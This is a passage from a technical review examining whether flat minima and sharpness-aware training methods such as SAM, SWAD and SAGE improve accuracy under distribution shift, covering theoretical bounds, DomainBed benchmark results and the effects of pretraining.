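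On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon measured $\sigma^x_{\max}=13.48$ and $\sigma^\theta_{\min}=4.55$, a ratio of about 3. In their robustness tests, an adversary could change a CIFAR image by a length of up to 0.5. At that ratio, guaranteeing robustness to these changes would require the loss to stay low for parameter changes of length up to 1.5. SAM's default radius is 0.05, a thirtieth of that, and flatness over that radius covers input changes of length up to 0.017. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the image, each value changes by less than a tenth of one of the 256 brightness levels.

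Yoo and Yoon also use the theorem in reverse, to argue that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, leads to flatter minima. If training keeps the loss low within some distance of every image, the loss should also stay low for small parameter changes. The ratio in this direction is $52.56/0.20\approx263$. Stability over an input distance of 1 thus guarantees flatness only over a parameter distance of 0.004, which in turn guarantees stability only over an input distance of 0.0013. The guaranteed input distance shrinks by a factor of nearly 800, although Yoo and Yoon consider the singular values moderate enough to prevent loose bounds.

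The formal result about augmentation is also weak. It compares the least flat zero-loss solution with augmentation to the least flat one without it. Without augmentation, the least flat solution has zero flatness, because the proof allows a model that has zero loss at the training points and positive loss everywhere else. Any augmentation that covers a small ball around each image raises that flatness above zero, but the comparison does not describe the solutions that training normally finds.

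The paper's experiments give mixed support. Three augmentation methods that sometimes produce near-copies of an image (AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix) led to flatter minima on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by all three measures. Networks trained with these methods also made fewer errors under adversarial changes of length up to 0.5. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, the methods again gave flatter minima by every measure, but the error rate under adversarial changes of length up to 0.25 rose by between 1.0 and 5.7 percentage points. The duality argument should work best for small input changes. Augmentation also changes the training data, so even the favourable results don't isolate the effect of flatness.

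### One parameter change for many examples

The matching $\Delta$ generally differs from example to example, while SAM uses the average loss after one parameter change shared by a whole batch, and the difference between these two cases can be large.

Suppose that 100 training inputs of length 10 are all at right angles to one another, and that a linear model with $\|w\|=5$ fits them exactly. The loss is half the squared error. Now every input shifts by a distance of 1 in the direction of $w$. Each output moves by 5, so the average loss rises from 0 to 12.5. For each example separately, a weight change of length 0.5 has the same effect. But if we apply one weight change of length 0.5 to all 100 examples, the average loss rises by at most

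$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\tfrac12(\Delta\cdot x_i)^2=\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2=0.125$$

Worst-case sharpness at the radius from the duality argument therefore understates the damage by a factor of 100. A single weight change that reproduces the shift on all the examples must have length 5, the same as $w$. The discrepancy shrinks as the batch gets smaller and disappears if SAM uses one example at a time. It is also smaller when the inputs point in similar directions, as real images often do.

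When every input shifts by the same amount $\delta$, adding $W\delta$ to the first layer's biases reproduces the shift for all examples at once, because $W(x+\delta)+b=Wx+(b+W\delta)$. One of the datasets that Schapiro and Zhao use has this kind of shift, with every pixel of every handwritten digit 1 higher than in training. A minimum that is flat out to a distance of at least $\|W\delta\|$ is then guaranteed to be robust to the shift. In the linear example, the bias would have to change by 5, ten times the distance needed to reproduce the shift for each example separately.

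Slopes that cancel in the average loss, as in Opazo's three-point example, still matter for individual examples. Opazo's corrected guarantee therefore includes a slope term. Let $h$ be the features entering the last layer, $d$ a change to them, $g$ the gradient of this example's loss with respect to $h$, and $D$ the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. Then

$$\ell(h+d)-\ell(h)\;\le\;\|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2$$

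The flatness of the average loss does not limit $\|g\|$. In Opazo's CIFAR-10 networks, the slope term was typically 10.6 times the original certificate's curvature term when the features changed by 0.1% of their length, and the two were about equal at 1%. The corrected bound held in all 71,680 cases tested. It was typically within 4% of the true rise for the smallest changes, but 38 times too high for changes of 1%. A guarantee about inputs also requires a limit on how fast the features change with the input.

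A common shortcut assumes from the start that one parameter change describes the whole difference between two datasets. *ZENITH* (2026) uses it to explain why flat minima improve test accuracy:

$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\approx L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*+\Delta\theta)\;\lesssim\;L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

The approximation treats the test loss as a shifted copy of the training loss. *ZENITH* justifies this on the grounds that training and test data come from the same distribution, so the curvature should be about the same. Distribution shift removes that justification. For example, a linear model might be trained on images of handwritten digits in which a corner pixel is always black, with value 0. The training loss is then perfectly flat with respect to that pixel's weight, because the weight never affects an output and the data contain no information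 about it. If the model is later used on digits that sit closer to the corner, the pixel is sometimes nonzero and the loss depends on its weight.

### The SWAD bound

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, took the other approach and bounded the error on a new domain directly. Their weight-averaging method later performed well on domain-generalization benchmarks, and the theorem is their explanation of why seeking flat minima should help. Let $\hat{\mathcal E}^\gamma(\theta)$ be the worst average training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of $\theta$, and $\mathcal E_T(\theta)$ the expected loss on the new domain $T$. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-p$,

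$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)\;<\;\hat{\mathcal E}^\gamma(\theta)+\tfrac12\overline{\mathrm{Div}}+\max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/p)}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples. The divergence between a training domain $S$ and the new domain is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event,

$$\mathrm{Div}(S,T)=2\sup_A|P_S(A)-P_T(A)|$$

and $\overline{\mathrm{Div}}$ is its average over the training domains. $N$ is the number of small balls that cover the parameter space, and $v_k$ measures how flexible the models in the $k$-th ball are.

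The proof has two steps. The first shows that, for a loss that cannot exceed 1, moving from the training distribution to the new one raises the expected loss by at most half the divergence. The second bounds the expected loss on the training distribution. Cha and colleagues take the parameters with the highest expected loss in each ball, and show that the expected loss is close to the training loss for all $N$ of these points at once. Any $\theta$ lies in some ball, so its expected loss is no higher than that of the ball's worst point. That point is within $\gamma$ of $\theta$, so its training loss is at most $\hat{\mathcal E}^\gamma(\theta)$.

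Low sharpness reduces only $\hat{\mathcal E}^\gamma(\theta)$. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) objects that this term and the divergence don't interact, so reducing sharpness lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large, small or absent. Cha and colleagues had conjectured that flat minima help more under domain shift than on ordinary test data, but their theorem doesn't imply this.

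The divergence also doesn't depend on how far the inputs move. If some event is certain in training and impossible in use, the divergence is 2. Half of it is 1, the highest possible loss, so the bound gives no information. This happens on PACS, one of the benchmarks Cha and colleagues used, where a model might train on photographs, cartoons and paintings and then be tested on sketches. It would also happen if every training image had an average brightness of exactly 0.50 and every new image 0.51, although a person could hardly tell the two sets apart. The duality argument implies that a flat minimum tolerates such small changes, but a bound based on the divergence cannot show this.

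Even without a shift, the confidence term makes the bound empty for realistic networks. Cha and colleagues used a network with about 23 million parameters, and PACS has about 10,000 images. The number of balls is $(\text{diameter}/\gamma)^d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and the diameter is that of the parameter space. Suppose the diameter is only ten times the radius. Leaving out the other quantities under the square root, the confidence term is about

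$$\sqrt{\frac{23{,}000{,}000\times\ln 10}{10{,}000}}\approx 73$$

for a loss that cannot exceed 1. A slightly different form in the appendix to *SWAD* gives about 51. Enlarging the radius until the diameter is only 1.01 times as large still leaves nearly 5. With a ratio of ten, bringing the term down to 0.1 would take about 5 billion images.

An upper bound on error can be far too high and still show which quantities matter. But a network with a smaller bound does not necessarily have a smaller error. Because of the rescaling problem, the bound can even differ between two networks that compute the same function.

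Cha and colleagues' other theorem compares the minimiser of $\hat{\mathcal E}^\gamma$ with the best model for the new domain. The gap between their errors is at most

$$\min_\theta\hat{\mathcal E}^\gamma(\theta)-\min_\theta\hat{\mathcal E}(\theta)+\overline{\mathrm{Div}}$$

plus two confidence terms. The first difference is near zero if a flat minimum with low training loss exists. The divergence now enters in full instead of by half, so non-overlapping domains contribute 2.

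A better proof could not remove the confidence term in general. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) studied smooth, convex problems with no distribution shift. They constructed cases in which a flat minimum of the training loss has an expected loss on new data that stays above a constant, while a sharp minimum generalises as well as possible. Here the divergence is zero and the worst nearby training loss can be low, so only the confidence term can account for the error. Gradient descent on the worst nearby loss can also find a flat solution that fails in this way, and they extend the negative result to SAM. These are worst cases, but they show that flatness does not guarantee good generalisation without further assumptions about the data or the model.

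*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) finds a similar limitation, again without any shift, for data whose labels depend on only a few directions in the input. Any bound that covers every training minimum with a Hessian trace below some cutoff becomes vacuous once the cutoff is large enough.

### When the labelling rule changes

The *SWAD* theorems assume a single labelling function $h$ for all domains, so an input that occurs in two domains has the same correct label in both. The assumption is reasonable for PACS, where a drawing and a photograph of a dog both count as "dog", but it rules out concept shift by definition.

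Cha and colleagues note that one can drop the assumption by adding a term for the difference between labelling functions. Let $h_S$ be the training rule and $h_T$ the new one, and let the loss count errors. A prediction that is wrong under $h_T$ must either be wrong under $h_S$ or fall on an input where the two rules disagree, so

$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb E_{x\sim T}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),h_S(x))\big]}_{\text{the SWAD bound applies here}}+\;\mathbb E_{x\sim T}\big[\ell(h_S(x),h_T(x))\big]$$

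The added term does not contain $\theta$, so no change to the training method, including one that finds flatter minima, can reduce it. Suppose a model classifies salaries as high or not, two countries set different thresholds for "high", and 20% of the salaries in the second country fall between those thresholds. The added term is then 0.2, and a model that has learned the first country's rule perfectly will misclassify 20% of the second country's salaries, however flat its minimum.

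*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* gives a more detailed account for squared error. Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the average labels for each input in the old and new domains, and $\bar f_S$ the average prediction of models from repeated training runs. If $\bar f_S$ matches the old rule wherever old and new inputs overlap, the squared error of that average prediction on the new domain is

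$$\int_{\text{overlap}}(f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx\;+\int_{\text{new inputs}}(f_T-\bar f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx$$

where $p_T$ is the density of inputs in the new domain. The first integral is the cost of a changed rule. The second is the cost of inputs that never occurred in training, where the result depends on how the network extrapolates. A shared labelling rule sets the first integral to zero but leaves the second. It also does not ensure that training finds the shared rule, since a network may have learned to recognise insects by the foliage around them.

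### Bounds that allow for small movements

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, address the divergence term's blindness to distance. They divide the space of labelled examples into $K$ cells. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other point in its cell. If $M$ is the highest possible loss and $n$ the number of examples, then with probability at least $1-p$

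$$\mathcal E_T\;\le\;\hat{\mathcal E}_S+M\,d_K+2\varepsilon+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/p)}{n}}$$

where $d_K$ adds up, over all the cells, the differences between the fractions of old and new examples that fall in each. An image that becomes slightly brighter may stay in its cell and add nothing to $d_K$. The less the model's loss varies with the input, the larger the cells can be for a given $\varepsilon$, and the more movement the bound tolerates. Robustness and shift therefore interact here, as they do not in the *SWAD* bound. The last term also doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

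The bound holds even if the two domains label inputs differently, because each cell contains inputs together with their labels. A relabelled example moves to another cell and increases $d_K$. But measuring $d_K$ requires labelled examples from the new domain, and anyone who has those can estimate the error directly.

Using many cells also loosens the bound. In a simulation with 500 training points, Zou and colleagues set $K=1{,}000$. With $p=0.05$, the last term is then about $5M$, five times the highest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing in this setting, even though it stays below an older one as the model grows. Using only 10 cells would reduce the term to about $0.6M$, but the cells would be so large that the loss could vary widely within each one.

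Zou and colleagues prove that $\varepsilon$ is at most a multiple of the sharpness plus a term that does not depend on the sharpness. Sharpness here means the squared length of the weights times the Hessian trace. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. It also assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the input within each cell. They derive similar relations for ridge regression and for a simple two-layer linear network, and say that a theorem for general models is still missing.

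Their ridge regression experiment shows how such a measure can mislead. Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the squared length of the weights. They trained linear models on 50 points and then gradually rotated the true weight vector, so the labelling rule changed while the inputs kept the same distribution. Models with a larger penalty had lower sharpness, and their loss rose less. But the sharpness in this case is

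$$\kappa=\|\hat\theta\|^2\;\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{X^{\top}X}{n}+\beta I\right)$$

where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs and $\hat\theta$ the learned weights. A larger penalty increases the trace, so by the plain Hessian the minimum becomes sharper. The product falls because the weights shrink.

Smaller weights are enough to explain the result. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1 and the model has learned a copy of it scaled by $c$. If the true vector then rotates by an angle $\alpha$, the expected squared error is $c^2-2c\cos\alpha+1$. At 180 degrees, where the rule has reversed, an exact copy has an error of 4 and a half-sized copy has an error of 2.25. With no rotation, their errors are 0 and 0.25. The half-sized copy does better after a large rotation because it makes smaller predictions. A model that always predicts zero is useless, with an error of 1 at every angle, yet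 it is the flattest model by this measure because its $\kappa$ is 0.

Schapiro and Zhao measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest average distance that examples must travel to turn one distribution into the other. A slight brightening of every image then counts as a small shift even if the two sets of images don't overlap. For a model $\theta_\mu$ on domain $\mu$ and a model $\theta_\nu$ on domain $\nu$, their bound has the form

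$$\mathcal E_\mu(\theta_\mu)\le\mathcal E_\nu(\theta_\nu)+S^\rho(\theta_\mu)+O\big(\|\theta_\mu-\theta_\nu\|+W(\mu,\nu)\big)+\text{a sampling term}$$

where $S^\rho$ is the worst-case sharpness within a radius $\rho$. The distance covers labels as well as inputs, so a changed labelling rule increases it.

Sharpness is again a separate term, so reducing it does not reduce the effect of the shift. The term comes from comparing the worst nearby loss on one domain with the ordinary loss on the other. If we compare only the same model's ordinary expected losses on the two domains, they differ by at most a constant times $W$, with no sharpness term. That constant is the steepness of the loss with respect to the inputs and labels. The duality argument suggests that some kinds of flatness could make it smaller near the training data, but Schapiro and Zhao treat it as fixed.

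They extend the bound to gradual shift, in which data arrive from a series of intermediate domains. One of their datasets consists of American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, in order of date. A model trained on the oldest portraits labels the next group itself, trains on those labels, and moves on to the next. Over $T$ steps with $n$ unlabelled examples each, the error can grow by an amount proportional to

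$$T\,(\text{average shift}+\text{average weight change}+\text{average sharpness})$$

plus sampling terms. In $T$ and $n$, the sampling terms shrink at the same rate as in a 2022 bound by Wang and colleagues for ordinary training, roughly $T/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt{nT}$. For finite data, the bound for SAM is looser, because it has extra terms for the sharpness, the weight change and the size of the weights. Schapiro and Zhao conjecture that a tighter bound would have to analyse the particular solutions that SAM finds, since their proof covers every model in the class.

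## Does training for flatness improve accuracy on shifted data?

The theoretical bounds are too loose to predict how much flatness helps, so researchers train the same network with and without a flatness method and compare its accuracy on data from a new source. Average gains range from a fraction of a percentage point to about five points, depending heavily on the baseline and on how the researchers choose the final model.

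### The DomainBed protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a shared testbed called DomainBed because earlier studies had used different datasets, networks and tuning rules, which made their results hard to compare. DomainBed has seven image datasets, each split into several domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The researchers hid one domain, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one, repeating this for each domain. They tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for every method. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks.

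Their baseline was plain training, which minimises the average loss over the pooled examples from all the training domains. It matched or beat methods designed for domain generalization. It reached 85.7% accuracy on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result they cite, and 67.5% on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, compared with 65.5%.

Plain training had looked weak mainly because researchers had used weaker training setups. Most earlier work on PACS used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, while DomainBed uses the larger ResNet-50. DomainBed also randomly crops, flips and recolours the training images, and turns 10% of them grey. These changes imitate some of the differences between domains, so training already exposes the network to a little of the shift.

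The choice of the final model can also distort the comparison. In ordinary machine learning, designers pick the settings and the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) that do best on held-out data from the same source as the test data. In domain generalization, they are not supposed to have such data. If they use labelled images from the hidden domain to choose, information about that domain leaks into the model. If 20 runs of a method differ in accuracy on that domain by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, picking the best run adds about 1.9 points on average, which is more than many published methods gain.

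Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject this "oracle" selection as a valid benchmark. When they report it for comparison, they allow each method only 20 evaluations on the hidden domain and do not choose among checkpoints. The legitimate alternatives are to choose by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, or to hide each training domain in turn and choose the settings that do best on average. Both methods can lead to poor choices. According to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), checkpoints that score well on held-out images from the training domains often do poorly on the new domain, probably because the held-out images contain the same spurious features as the training images.

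### SWAD and SAM on DomainBed

SWAD, the weight-averaging method described earlier, was the first clear success for flatness on this testbed. Cha and colleagues used held-out images from the training domains to choose which training steps to average, so the hidden domain did not influence the choice. In 2021 they reported that average accuracy over five of the datasets was 63.3% with plain training, 65.3% with the best competing method, and 66.9% with SWAD.

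The 65.3% figure combines the best earlier result on each dataset. The best single method, CORAL, averaged 64.5%. The 63.3% for plain training came from DomainBed's original runs, but Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on DomainNet, the largest dataset. Longer training alone raised plain training's accuracy there from 40.9% to 44.0%. In their own rerun, plain training averaged 64.2%, so the like-for-like gain from SWAD was 2.7 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues later reran both methods in *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* and got 63.3% for plain training and 65.3% for SWAD, a gain of 2.0 points.

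SAM, which seeks flatness more directly, did less well. It averaged 64.5% accuracy in Cha and colleagues' experiments, only 0.3 points above their rerun of plain training. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, it reached 43.3%, compared with 47.8% for plain training. Combining SAM with SWAD gave 65.5%, worse than SWAD alone. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the parameters vary less during training, so there is less to gain from averaging them. They also found that plain training's accuracy on PACS fluctuates a lot between checkpoints. Averaging reduces this variation, which could help even if flatness had no effect.

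Zhang and colleagues compared nine optimisers on the same five datasets and a sixth, NICO++. Adam, a common version of gradient descent that DomainBed uses by default, averaged 65.6% accuracy, and SAM averaged 66.4%. AdaBelief, a variant of Adam not designed to find flat minima, came close to SAM with 66.2%. Their own method, FAD, had the highest average, 67.6%. It penalises both the largest nearby rise in the loss and the largest nearby gradient.

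SAM's steps take longer than Adam's, so a fair test should give Adam more steps. On four of the datasets, 5,000 steps of SAM took 3,326 seconds on average and reached 77.1% accuracy. Adam reached 76.2% after 10,000 steps, which took 3,050 seconds, and 77.3% after 15,000 steps, which took 4,479 seconds. SAM led by about a point for similar training time, but Adam caught up when it ran longer. FAD reached 78.7% after 5,058 seconds, 1.4 points above Adam's 15,000-step result.

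The accuracy gains had little relation to how much each method flattened the loss. When sketches were held out of training on PACS, the final Hessian trace was 1,382 for Adam, 7.6 for SAM and 4.6 for FAD. Average accuracy across the four held-out domains was 84.2%, 85.3% and 88.2%, respectively. SAM reduced the trace about 180-fold relative to Adam but was 1.1 points more accurate, while FAD reduced it by about another 40% and was 2.9 points more accurate than SAM.

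### How much pretraining explains

The ResNet-50 networks had already learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs, before this training began. More recent work often starts from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (Ballas and Diou, 2026) reports results for the five datasets when training starts from CLIP. The table shows them beside the ResNet-50 results of Cha and colleagues. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly in the hidden domain.

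| Starting model | Training method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Plain (rerun) | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | Plain | 95.9 | 81.9 | 84.1 | 56.1 | 59.5 | 75.5 |
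| ViT-B/16, CLIP | SAM | 96.6 | 82.9 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 59.8 | 76.2 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | SAGE | 97.4 | 85.5 | 87.1 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 78.9 |

With plain training, changing the starting model from ResNet-50 to CLIP adds 11.3 points, about four times SWAD's gain and 16 times what SAM adds to CLIP. The two models differ in architecture as well as pretraining, since CLIP's image network here is a transformer (ViT-B/16) and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. CLIP's training images came from the web and probably included many sketches, cartoons and paintings. If so, part of the improvement comes from pretraining on images like those in the hidden domain, rather than from a better ability to handle unfamiliar domains.

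PACS now leaves little room for improvement. TerraIncognita is still hard, and SAM gains only 0.1 points on it. The best method in the table is SAGE, which Ballas and Diou designed to optimize for both flatness and agreement between domains.

### Flatness and agreement between domains

A model can sit at a flat minimum of the average loss while its training domains pull it in different directions. Ballas and Diou show how this can hurt accuracy on new domains. They assume that the $K$ training domains and the new domain are independent draws from one population of domains. Let $\bar H$ be the Hessian of the loss averaged over that population, and let $\Sigma_g$ measure how much the gradients of individual domains differ at the best parameters for the population. If training finds the minimum for its $K$ domains, and random noise of size $\sigma$ then disturbs each parameter, the expected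 loss exceeds the best possible by approximately

$$\frac{1}{2K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g\right)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\bar H)$$

The first term is the loss due to disagreement between domains, and the second is the loss due to sharpness. A one-parameter model shows why lowering the second term can raise the first. Suppose each domain has the loss $\tfrac12a\theta^2+b\theta$, where $b$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The best parameter for the whole population is $\theta=0$, but the best for a single domain is $1/a$ or $-1/a$.

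If $a=0.01$, the loss is very flat, but the domains' minima lie at 100 and −100. Three training domains can't split evenly between the two, so training ends far from zero, and the disagreement term is about 17. If $a=100$, the loss is 10,000 times as sharp, but the minima lie at 0.01 and −0.01 and the disagreement term is only 0.0017. Ballas and Diou prove that, in general, neither $\mathrm{tr}(\bar H)$ nor $\mathrm{tr}(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g)$ limits the size of the other.

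The theorem supports agreement more strongly than flatness. The sharpness term comes only from the added noise, which represents things like imprecise optimisation. Without noise, only the disagreement term remains, and for a given $\Sigma_g$ it is smaller at sharper minima. The formula is also an approximation that improves with the number of training domains, and PACS has only three of them. A new domain such as sketches may not resemble a random draw from the same population as photographs and paintings.

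SAGE changes SAM's uphill step to move each layer's weights equally far in all the directions that the gradient contains, so the largest parts of the gradient do not dominate. SAGE also adds random noise to the downhill step, with more noise when the training domains' gradients point in different directions. The noise is meant to drive the parameters away from places where these gradients conflict.

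On OfficeHome, SAGE reached 87.1%, or 86.8% without the noise, while SAM reached 85.4%, so most of SAGE's advantage there came from the different uphill step. An earlier method by Ballas and Diou that seeks only agreement averaged 77.1% over the five datasets, against SAM's 76.2%. These results suggest that flatness and agreement can both help, but do not show that both are necessary in deep networks. Ballas and Diou also describe the link between their theorem and their method as "motivational rather than formal".

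### Rotated digits, corrupted images and fake speech

DomainBed trains on several domains at once. Schapiro and Zhao tested the harder case in which a model learns from one domain and must work on another. They compared Adam with SAM and seven variants of SAM on four datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, which they brightened or rotated by 60 degrees after training. The third is a table of forest types, ordered by distance from water, and the fourth contains the school portraits described earlier, ordered by date.

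They report that SAM beats Adam by 4.76% on average and that the strongest variants beat it by 8.01%. These are relative gains, equivalent to 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points. The second figure uses the best variant for each dataset, chosen by accuracy on the new domain, which is the kind of selection that DomainBed discourages. The best single variant, FriendlySAM, gained 5.1 points. A more serious problem is that the SAM runs used a learning rate of 0.01 and the Adam baseline used 0.001, so the comparison can't separate the effect of SAM from the effect of the learning rate, which itself influences flatness.

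| Accuracy on the new domain (%) | Adam | SAM | FriendlySAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated 60 degrees | 25.3 | 26.1 | 26.8 |
| Digits, brightened | 85.0 | 93.9 | 95.6 |
| Forest types | 69.8 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Portraits | 86.4 | 87.8 | 90.8 |

Most of SAM's average gain comes from the brightened digits. Flatness should help there according to the duality argument, since one change to the first layer's biases reproduces the shift. Rotation moves every stroke to different pixels, and no comparable change to the parameters reproduces it for all images. On the rotated digits, SAM gained 0.8 points, which is within the variation between runs, and the models still misclassified about three quarters of the digits.

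More varied training data almost completely solve the same problem. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, plain training on digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45 and 75 degrees gave 99.0% accuracy on digits rotated by 60 degrees, an angle not in the training data. The two studies used different networks, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than 70 points.

Yoo and Yoon also tested their augmented networks on images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, which gives indirect evidence about flatness. PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures and had led to flatter minima, cut the error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 30.5% to 10.6%. But in domain generalization, PixMix lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on PACS and 4.5 points on OfficeHome. StyleAug, which changes the style of images, led to sharper minima on CIFAR-10 by two of three measures and barely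 changed the error rate on corrupted images, yet it gave the largest gain of any augmentation on PACS, 3.9 points. The simplest explanation is that an augmentation helps when it resembles the shift, since PACS domains differ mostly in style.

The evidence for SAM is more consistent in speech deepfake detection, where a model must tell real voices from synthetic ones. In *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on clean English recordings with six kinds of fake, then tested them on eight collections with new kinds of fake, new languages or poorer sound. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real voices.

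SAM had a lower average error than Adam in 47 of the 56 combinations of model and test set. For one model, it cut the error from 8.1% to 4.6% on recordings that had passed through telephone-style compression and transmission. But on WaveFake, which contains English and Japanese speech, SAM raised the error of two models by more than six percentage points, in one case from 30.3% to 37.0%. Results on that set varied widely across the three runs of each model, so the exact size of these increases is uncertain.

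Pretraining again mattered more than flatness on the hardest realistic test, which used recordings collected under uncontrolled conditions. A detector called AASIST, trained from scratch, had an error of 34.3% with Adam and 33.3% with SAM. When Huang and colleagues placed AASIST on top of XLS-R, a speech model pretrained on many languages, the error was 6.9% with Adam and 6.3% with SAM.

### Tasks where flatness methods do not help

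In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022), Kaddour, Liu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing SAM and stochastic weight averaging (SWA) on 42 tasks involving images, language and graphs (networks of linked items such as interacting proteins). They left out domain generalization because Cha and colleagues had already compared the two methods there. Their results therefore show how dependable flatness methods are in general, but not how well these methods handle shift.

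The reported payoffs are asymmetric, with a worst loss of 0.30 percentage points and a best gain of 2.60, although individual results include losses of up to 0.46 points. In three tasks, neither SAM nor SWA beat ordinary training. The better choice also depended on the type of task. SAM did best in most of the language tasks, where SWA often made no difference or did harm. On graphs, SWA improved 10 of the 12 results and SAM only four. The choice of network could also reverse the outcome. In predicting citations between papers, SAM gained 1.32 points with one kind of graph network and lost 0.31 with another.

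Kaddour and colleagues closely examined one failure, on a task where the model predicts the functions of proteins. They measured the training loss and the test loss along straight lines in parameter space from Adam's solution to SWA's and from Adam's to SAM's. On both lines, the point with the lowest training loss was far from the point with the lowest test loss. Moving to the middle of a training-loss basin helps little if the test-loss basin is somewhere else. Distribution shift can separate the two basins in the same way.

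### Do the benchmarks test the shifts that matter?

A method can do better on shifted data just because it does better on all data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks, and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data. They plotted both on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the probability below it. For most of the shifts they tested, the models fell close to a straight line. On a new version of CIFAR-10's test set, for example, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. Tuning, early stopping and adding more training data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it.

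Suppose that, across models, accuracy on new data rises with accuracy on familiar data along a line with a slope of 1 on probit-scaled axes, and that a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has 80% on new data. A method that raises accuracy on familiar data to 92% should then raise accuracy on new data to about 83.3%, without any special robustness. To show that flatness itself protects against shift, an experiment has to show that flatter models do better on new data than other models with the same accuracy on familiar data.

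In Cha and colleagues' tests on PACS, SWAD scored 97.7% on held-out images from the training domains and 87.1% on the hidden domain. CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another, scored almost the same on the training domains, 97.6%, but only 83.8% on the hidden one. Better accuracy on the training domains therefore can't explain SWAD's result on the hidden domain. SAM raised accuracy on the training domains from 96.6% to 97.4%, but its gain on the hidden domain, from 85.3% to 85.5%, was not statistically significant.

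The line also does not hold for some shifts that matter in practice. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. Strong data augmentation only narrowed this range. A hospital that chose a model by its accuracy on familiar images could get either extreme, so a training method that reliably produced the better models would be valuable.

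Spurious features can make the model that is more accurate on the training domains less accurate on the hidden one. In Colored MNIST, one of DomainBed's seven datasets, a digit's colour usually predicts the right label in the training domains but the wrong one in the hidden domain. Suppose colour gives the right label for 90% of the digits in one training domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the hidden domain, while shape gives the right label for 75% in all three. A model that relies on colour will score about 85% on held-out training digits and 10% on the hidden domain. Any selection rule based on accuracy in the training domains will select it over the model that relies on shape.

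*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern in practice. Standard methods did well where colour still predicted the label in the usual way and badly where that relation was reversed. Adding a third training domain with the usual relation did not help much, but adding one with the reversed relation brought accuracy in the worst domain much closer to the typical level.

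The averages reported for SWAD, FAD and SAGE all leave out Colored MNIST. The datasets they include change how objects look but keep the labelling rule roughly the same, which is the kind of shift the *SWAD* theorems assume. The closest test of a spurious feature in those experiments uses ImageNet objects on misleading backgrounds, where Cha and colleagues found that SWAD raised accuracy only from 8.7% to 11.8%.

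## Is flatness itself the cause of the gains?

Flatness is itself a proxy for low error on unseen data. Nobody can lower that error directly, so SAM lowers the sharpness of the training loss instead. The accuracy gains from SAM and SWAD do not show that the proxy works, because both methods also change other things about a network. Experiments that measure both sharpness and accuracy have found that flatter models often do no better, and that SAM can improve a network while making its minimum sharper.

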